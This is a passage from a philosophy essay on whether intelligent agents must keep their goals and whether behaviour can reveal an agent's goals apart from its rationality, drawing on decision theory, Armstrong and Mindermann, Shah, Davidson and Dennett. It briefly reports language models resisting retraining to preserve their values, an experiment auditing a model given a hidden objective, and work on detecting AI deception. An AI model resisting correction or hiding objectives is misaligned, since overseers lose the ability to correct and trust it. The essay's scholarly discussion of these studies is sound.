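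### What kind of goal an agent has

The argument also works better for some goals than for others. A man who wants a cup of coffee may lose nothing if a pill removes the craving, because he wants the coffee only as long as he feels like having it. The father who refuses to stop loving his daughter wants her to be safe even if he stops caring about her, so he would regard his own indifference as another danger to her.

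The difference affects how an agent should evaluate its future. Let *s*(*t*) be the state of the world in year *t*, and let *u*(*t*) be the utility function the agent has in that year. An agent whose concern does not depend on its future wants scores a plan by

V = Σ *u*(1)(*s*(*t*)), summed over every year *t*.

It judges every year by the utility function it has now, in year 1. An agent that wants to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time scores a plan by

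V = Σ *u*(*t*)(*s*(*t*)), summed over every year *t*.

Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips a year for three years. If it takes the pill at the end of the first year, it will make 150 thumbtacks in each of the remaining two. On Southan and colleagues' view, an agent goes wrong only if it fails a goal it has at the time. If we add a rule that fits this view, we get three answers.

| How the machine scores a plan | Keep the goal | Take the pill | Result |
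|---|---|---|---|
| Count paperclips in all three years | 300 | 100 | Refuse |
| Count whatever it wants in each year | 300 | 400 | Take the pill |
| Count failures at a goal while it has that goal | 0 | 0 | Either is permissible |

A machine that judged each year by whatever it wanted that year would look for the goal that was easiest to satisfy, such as wanting there to be sand on beaches, and adopt it at once instead of settling for thumbtacks. Southan and colleagues do not rely on this rule, since they claim only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that it satisfies anything.

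The usual paperclip machine's goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible across all years, whether or not it feels like having them. Taking the pill is therefore instrumentally irrational for that machine unless something like Alice's steel makes up for the lost paperclips. But the definition of instrumental rationality does not require every agent to have a goal of this kind. An agent whose goals all resembled the craving for coffee could be excellent at choosing means and still have no reason to protect its goals. People could perhaps build such an agent, though the ability to plan over many years is of little use without some concern for what happens in them.

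In experiments, some language models have resisted retraining in ways that would preserve their existing values, but this does not show that rationality requires them to.

### Totschnig's autonomous agent

In the pill case, the agent understands its goal perfectly and somebody offers to replace it. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) thinks a general intelligence might come to change its goal in a different way. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, he starts by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers usually mean that a machine can operate without human guidance, and they assume it has a fixed goal by which to judge its actions. Philosophers usually mean the ability to "give oneself the law", which includes choosing one's goal.

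Totschnig observes that assembly-line robots work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings. A robot that could also work in a busy street would be more autonomous in the engineers' sense, but not in the philosophers' sense if it still had no say in its goals.

The standard objection to full autonomy in a machine is the argument for goal-content integrity. Totschnig replies that the argument rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today, only that one is possible.

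Suppose, for example, that a nun has devoted her life to serving God, and she slowly comes to believe that God does not exist. She follows the evidence without setting out to change her goal or asking whether losing her faith would serve God, and her goal no longer has anything to refer to. If she refused to consider the evidence in order to protect her goal, she would be less epistemically rational. An agent that keeps learning may therefore be unable to guarantee that its final goal will survive.

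But her loss of faith does not determine what she will want next. She may devote herself to the sick because she already cared about them, and somebody else in her position might take up gambling. The paperclip machine has no other goals, and it is unlikely to discover that paperclips do not exist. It may have to decide what counts as a paperclip when its understanding of physics improves, as the diamond machine had to decide about carbon-14. Bostrom grants that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new picture of the world, but he treats this as restating the old goal in new terms. Whether or not we call the result a new goal, it will still be about something very like paperclips.

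According to Totschnig, an agent that can change its goals uses its values to guide the change. A defender of Bostrom can reply that these values were the agent's real final goals all along. Totschnig might answer that values such as honesty or kindness are not outcomes that an agent tries to maximise, so they can guide a choice of goals without being goals themselves. That would describe many people fairly, but it would give no reason to expect a machine to have such values if nobody had given it any.

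*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article, raises the practical difficulty that researchers have no widely agreed mechanism by which a machine that maximises utility could derive a new final utility function. Some branches of AI instead define a goal as a state of the world that a machine either has or has not brought about. A machine with this kind of goal might aim for enough paperclips rather than as many as possible, and it need not have a single final goal that governs the others. Researchers have studied how it could select among its existing goals, but they have not agreed on how it could add new ones.

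The Ethics Blog (2022) objects that Totschnig projects a human self-image onto future machines. Totschnig criticises others for picturing a general AI as a more powerful version of today's specialised systems, but he then pictures it as a person who critically reconsiders her aims. This is a good objection to the prediction that intelligent machines will reconsider their aims. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they could, since people are general intelligences and sometimes reconsider their final goals.

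Totschnig's claim is also compatible with a highly intelligent paperclip machine that never reconsiders its final goal. To rule that machine out, he would have to show that growing knowledge must eventually change every final goal, including the goal of making pieces of wire of a fixed alloy and shape. And if some machines do revise their final goals, some of them may start with good ones. A machine that started out caring for hospital patients might conclude, as it learned more about the world, that something else was worth more of its time.

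## Whether behaviour shows where rationality ends and goals begin

Suppose the machine that cares for hospital patients stops visiting them. It may have changed its goal, or it may have kept its goal but planned its day badly or wrongly believed that the patients had gone home. Someone who only watches the machine sees the same behaviour in all three cases. If the structural claim is true of the machine, a different part of it has changed in each case. Economists and AI researchers have both studied how much behaviour can reveal about these differences.

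### Two people who make the same bets

Clara thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2. Her roof leaks, so a pound is worth twice as much to her if it rains. Leo thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, and a pound is worth the same to him in any weather. A bookmaker offers them bets that pay *r* pounds if it rains and *d* pounds if it stays dry, with a negative number for a loss. They score a bet as follows:

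Clara: 1/2 · 2*r* + 1/2 · *d* = *r* + *d*/2

Leo: 2/3 · *r* + 1/3 · *d*

Clara's score is always 1.5 times Leo's, so they accept and refuse the same bets.

| Bet | Clara's score | Leo's score | Both of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2 if it rains, lose 3 if dry | 0.5 | 0.33 | Accept |
| Win 1 if it rains, lose 3 if dry | −0.5 | −0.33 | Refuse |

If the evidence supports a probability of 1/2, Leo's belief is epistemically irrational and Clara's is not. But no record of their bets on the weather, however long, would show which of them has the mistaken belief.

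The same thing can happen with any probabilities. Let *p*(*s*) be an agent's probability for a state of the world *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) its utility for outcome *x* in that state. Choose any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state. A second agent with

*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) · *a*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*t*) · *a*(*t*), summed over all states *t*, and *w*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) / *a*(*s*)

will have the same preferences, because the change in its probabilities cancels the change in its utilities. Setting *a* to 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Clara into Leo. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes four forms of it.

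The problem matters because a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 seems to rule it out. If a person's preferences among acts obey the theorem's six axioms, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, one of these axioms, State Neutrality, requires her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. Clara obeys it, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. Savage's method then gives her a probability of 2/3 for rain, which is Leo's belief, not hers. The method finds a unique probability only by assuming that a pound has the same utility in every state, and Clara's choices cannot show that this assumption is false. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assumption "ultimately arbitrary and untestable."

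The error can be much larger than Clara's. Baccelli imagines an expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but his victory would make her so miserable that money would mean nothing to her. She would never bet anything on him, so her bets suggest that she thinks he cannot win.

This is hard to fix by describing outcomes more fully, so that Clara receives either "a pound while the roof leaks" or "a pound while it doesn't", because Savage's theorem requires preferences over acts that assign any outcome to any state. Clara would then have to say how much she would like a pound while rain comes through her roof on a dry day.

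In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) quotes a letter in which Savage admitted to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem is "serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists replied that the true probabilities don't matter, since either set predicts the same choices. Tsakas answers that people often want to know somebody's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. For example, an investor might ask a property expert about future house prices to help her make her own decisions. We also need to know what an agent believes to judge whether it is epistemically rational.

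Tsakas proposes betting instead on whether an aeroplane has seeded the clouds. A fair coin decides whether it does, and seeding makes rain certain. If the plane stays on the ground, the chance of rain is unchanged. The bookmaker sells a ticket that pays 1 pound if the plane stayed on the ground, but cancels the sale if it doesn't rain. Clara gives rain without seeding a probability of 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 and rain with seeding 1/2, so she will pay up to 1/3 of a pound. Leo's figures are 1/3 and 1/2, so he will pay up to 2/5 of a pound. The leaking roof no longer matters, because money changes hands only if it rains.

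This separates Clara from Leo as long as neither cares why it rained. If Clara valued a pound a third more in natural rain than in artificial rain, she would also pay 0.40. Tsakas acknowledges that the method needs an untestable assumption of this kind, but an observer can choose a bet for which it is plausible, since few people with a leaking roof care whether an aeroplane caused the rain.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids Savage's impossible acts by having the agent rank only propositions it thinks could be true. But the corresponding theorem, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, determines the agent's beliefs even less precisely than Savage's. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 1/2, with a desirability of 1 for rain and −1 for dry weather. Another gives rain a probability of 2/3, with desirabilities of 0.75 and −1.5. Weighted by probability, each agent's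 desirabilities average 0. With suitable values for more detailed propositions, the two agents rank everything identically, even though only the second thinks rain is more likely than dry weather.

The philosopher James Joyce considers this a merit of Jeffrey's theory, because he doesn't think reasonable conditions on preferences should be enough to determine a person's beliefs. He would add axioms about which events the person considers more likely than others. An observer who used these axioms would need some information about her beliefs before drawing conclusions from her choices.

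### A machine with three buttons

A similar difficulty arises when an observer tries to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that can press two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0 every turn. If someone else presses a third button, X, the machine switches to B1, and pressing X again switches it back. After many turns, it shuts off.

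Suppose the machine runs for 100 turns and somebody presses X once, after turn 60. The machine presses B0 60 times and B1 40 times in total. Armstrong suggests three goals it might have.

| What the machine wants | Presses that serve this goal | What pressing X did |
|---|---|---|
| To press B0 | 60 of 100 | Overrode its wishes, like forced brain surgery |
| To press B1 | 40 of 100 | Freed it from an annoying obligation |
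| To press B0 or B1, depending on X | 100 of 100 | Changed what it enjoys |

Each goal comes with a different account of the machine's rationality. Only on the third account does it always do what it wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the example. A policy π specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's goal. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent if

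*p*(*R*) = π.

If an observer already knows an agent's whole policy, further observation adds no information. Many combinations of rationality and goals would still produce that policy, so the observer can't tell from behaviour alone which combination the agent has.

The game in which reversing a player's goal changed her move from A to B illustrates one of these pairs. If we also reverse how she chooses, so that she picks the move with the lowest expected utility, she goes back to A.

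| | Picks the highest expected utility | Picks the lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | A | B |
| Wants to lose | B | A |

Seeing a player choose A does not show whether she is a good player trying to win or a perverse one trying to lose. Likewise, Caligula may be an expert at causing suffering, or he may want to relieve it and always choose the worst available means.

Two other kinds of pair also fit any policy. One has a perfect planner and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. The other has a planner that produces the same policy for every reward function, so the agent could want anything. When the man who wants health more than anything lights a cigarette out of habit, the first pair implies that he wanted exactly that cigarette at that moment, and the second implies that he would have lit it whatever he wanted.

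These possibilities matter in practice for an AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching them. Mindermann and Armstrong show that if the system acts on a wrong guess about the reward function, its observations cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

They compare the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison helps because both arguments show that a conclusion needs an extra premise. But what the smoker wants is a fact about him, not a claim about what he ought to want, so we might find the missing premise in psychology.

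### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference does not solve the problem. Armstrong had at first thought it might, because a planner that always does the worst thing seems needlessly complicated. Their four-step proof measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, known as the Kolmogorov complexity K.

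1. A short program can apply any planner to its reward function and produce the policy. So K(π) is at most K(*p*, *R*) plus a small constant, and no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Another short program can take the policy and write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does. It can then add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. So this pair is at most slightly more complex than the policy.
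3. The perfect planner with its tailored reward is therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning covers the planner that ignores its reward.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair (*p*, *R*) into the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* treats a reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Two more turn it back. The two pairs therefore differ in complexity by at most a small constant.

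A small constant can still matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times more probable than the other. But which pair gets this advantage may depend on the choice of programming language, which is not evidence about the person.

The proof's dependence on language is also a weakness. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair needs a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the operations in the proof take little code. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

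They also conjecture that the pair we would consider correct is much more complicated than these strange ones. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, so the correct pair would need information that is not in the policy. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about reversed pairs does not depend on it.

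Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who republished Armstrong's post, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considered the proof suggestive, but it doesn't clearly extend to the other ways machine learning favours simple solutions.

A commenter thought he could rule out the reversed goals because he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Under the reversed pair, he wanted to stab himself and failed. Armstrong replied that ruling out a particular reward function is easy, but a vast number of others remain, many simpler than the right one. The sandwich also does not rule out the reversed pair by itself, since that pair predicts it too. The commenter rejected the pair because he assumed that people usually manage to do what they want in easy cases.

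### Every policy maximises something

The perfect planner with its tailored reward also causes trouble for the idea that a superintelligence must have goals because it maximises expected utility. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah considers an agent whose action *a* depends on the whole history *h* of what has happened so far. He defines

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

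Whatever an agent does, some utility function gives it the maximum at every step. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, though neither seems to want anything. As with Broome's Maurice, any behaviour is consistent if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

Shah's point is about what we can infer, so it doesn't count against the possibility claim. A paperclip machine may well exist, but we can't conclude that a machine has such a goal just because it is intelligent and nobody can exploit its preferences. Shah thinks the twitching robot could even be intelligent, if it predicted the world accurately but never used its predictions to choose its movements.

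Defenders of the possibility claim therefore also need a stricter notion of a goal. If maximising some utility function were enough, anything that twitched would count as an agent with the goal of twitching. Armstrong's test is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. It is stricter because it concerns what happens in the world, not each of the agent's movements. A machine that still produces paperclips after a flood, a strike and a steel shortage passes, but the twitching robot passes only if we count the twitching itself as an outcome.

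### Presuming that others are rational

People still regularly work out what others want. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained how people do something similar when they come to understand a stranger's language. We need to know what a speaker believes to work out what her sentences mean, and vice versa. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he proposed holding one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter does this by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, which Davidson called the principle of charity. If she says an unfamiliar word whenever it rains, the word probably means "rain".

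Davidson regarded charity as part of what interpretation is, not an optional rule of thumb. In a passage that Lander University (2005) quotes, he extends it from words to attitudes and behaviour, and asks us to see others as "more or less rational creatures" in a world much like our own.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar method to anything whose behaviour we want to predict. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his instructions. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its circumstances and purpose, and predict that it will use those beliefs to pursue what it wants. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a thing's behaviour well, the thing really has beliefs.

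If they are right, we cannot discover an agent's goals first and then measure how rationally it pursues them, because we have to assume some rationality to find any goals. We can still recognise particular failures of rationality. We call Broome's man irrational for singing in the burning hotel only because we assume he otherwise behaves like someone who knows what fire does and wants to live. If nothing he ever did made sense, we would have no grounds for saying he intended to survive.

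This dependence does little to restrict what an agent's goal can be. A paperclip machine that buys steel when it is cheap, repairs its furnaces and corrects its forecasts has the "overall coherence and correctness" that Davidson looks for. We would find its behaviour easy to interpret, even though we would struggle to sympathise with it.

Dennett's approach also suggests an answer to the reversed pairs. One could say that a number is a reward rather than a penalty because the agent tends to bring about outcomes with high numbers. An engineer can write the same chess program to maximise a score or to minimise a loss, and nobody would say that the second version wants to lose. The reversed pair would then describe the same agent in a different notation. This answer assumes that wanting something is steering towards it, so it will not convince someone who thinks an addict can sincerely want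 to stop and still work against himself every day. It also does not rule out describing the agent as a perfect planner whose reward function fits every mistake.

### Assumptions that observation does not supply

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility that people's goals can be known. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

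A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested assuming that agents learn. Suppose a hungry toddler repeatedly sees a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The commenter inferred that she prefers the cupcake and had chosen the cricket by mistake. That inference is reasonable for the toddler, but a smoker also lights up more reliably after years of practice, and many smokers would not accept that this shows what they most want.

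Systems that infer mental states usually make assumptions like these. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer a simulated agent's desire, belief and current goal from its movements. It assumes that the agent takes something close to the shortest path to its goal, since strongly irrational routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. The researchers can check the model's answers against the correct ones in the simulator, but they do not claim that behaviour alone would determine the correct answers.

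*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) also gives agents based on language models fixed beliefs and motives, such as a desire for wealth, and tests how much of these an observer can infer from thousands of decisions. It points out that an agent that helps another may be altruistic, may expect a favour in return or may be building a coalition. Without access to the agent's reasoning, an observer cannot tell from the act of helping which motive the agent has.

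In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent is guided by a model of the world and derive bounds on how it may behave in environments where nobody has observed it. Even with this assumption, there is a limit to how precisely anyone can predict what the agent will do from its past behaviour.

### Looking inside

Armstrong says that studying the wiring of a person's brain might teach an observer more than behaviour does, but that this would also need extra assumptions. The simplest case is a machine with an explicit utility function. Shah would usually expect a machine that maximises one to pursue a recognisable goal, because a function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple. If an engineer opened the paperclip machine and found a paperclip counter and a procedure that searched for plans to raise the count, they would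 have good evidence that the machine was not just twitching.

No one has found such a counter in a language model. But researchers can strengthen the patterns of activity associated with honesty or malice and observe the effects, which tells them more than reading the model's answers would. When Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, three of the four teams of auditors discovered it, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data. So studying a model's internal activity can help to identify an objective, at least when experimenters have put one there.

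Findings are harder to interpret when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a number inside a network rises whenever a certain plan becomes more likely to succeed. The number might represent how much the system wants the plan to succeed, or only how likely it thinks success is. Researchers could raise the number artificially and watch what the system does. But if the system then put more effort into the plan, the change might have made it either want success more or think success more likely, as with Clara and Leo.

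*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs. If we know that a dog wants some unattended food, we can infer where it thinks the food is from where it goes. With AI systems, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief. According to the paper, the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what a system claims to believe.

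Knowing how a system was made can help fill this gap, but it may reveal only what the maker wanted. Armstrong describes a chess program that always tries to keep its bishops, and asks whether keeping them is its goal, or whether its goal is to win and bad code makes it overvalue them. The programmer's notes might record that she meant it to win, but the program, like the dopamine machine, acts on what she wrote. For a trained network, the training record shows which behaviour its developers rewarded, and several different goals could have produced that behaviour.

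Evolutionary fitness is an even less reliable guide to people's goals. One commenter thought we could settle the case of the three buttons by checking whether pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, which would suggest that X had damaged the agent. Mindermann and Armstrong reject the assumption behind such proposals, that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. A woman who takes a vow of celibacy has fewer children, but we would not conclude that something had damaged her ability to pursue her goals.

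### When there is nothing to find

All these methods look for a division between goals and rationality, but some agents may not have one. A commenter asked Armstrong what his pen wants, since it leaves marks on paper until someone presses a button to retract the tip. The sensible answer is nothing. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like the machine with three buttons, because random considerations sway them and we aren't sure whether these are relevant.

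His machine is closer to the pen than to a person. He specifies its complete algorithm, so we know exactly how it works, and the algorithm contains no score and no comparison between options. The three goals are three ways of describing the machine, and there is no hidden fact about which one is right.

Another commenter concluded that an agent has a true division into planner and reward only if somebody built it from those two parts. The commenter is right that such a division is a fact about how an agent works, and that an agent doesn't have to have one just because a formula can represent it that way. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that only design can produce the two parts, because training or evolution might also produce them.

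An agent's goals and rationality can be separate even if nobody can find the division from outside. If engineers sealed the paperclip machine in a steel box, its counter and its search procedure would still be separate parts. Clara and Leo make the same bets on the rain, but a dry day would surprise her less than him. So showing that behaviour fits many combinations of goals and rationality does not refute the structural claim, just as it does not refute the claim that Clara has a definite belief about the weather.

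People probably fall somewhere between the sealed machine and the pen. A woman flying to her sister's wedding has a goal and some beliefs about airports. If she goes to the wrong terminal, we can confidently say she made a mistake and did not secretly want to miss the flight. A smoker who lights a cigarette after dinner every night, enjoys it and regrets it is much harder to interpret. A scientist who knew everything about the smoker's brain might find one process that drew him to the cigarette and another that produced the regret, and still have to decide whether to call the first a goal or a failure of self-control.
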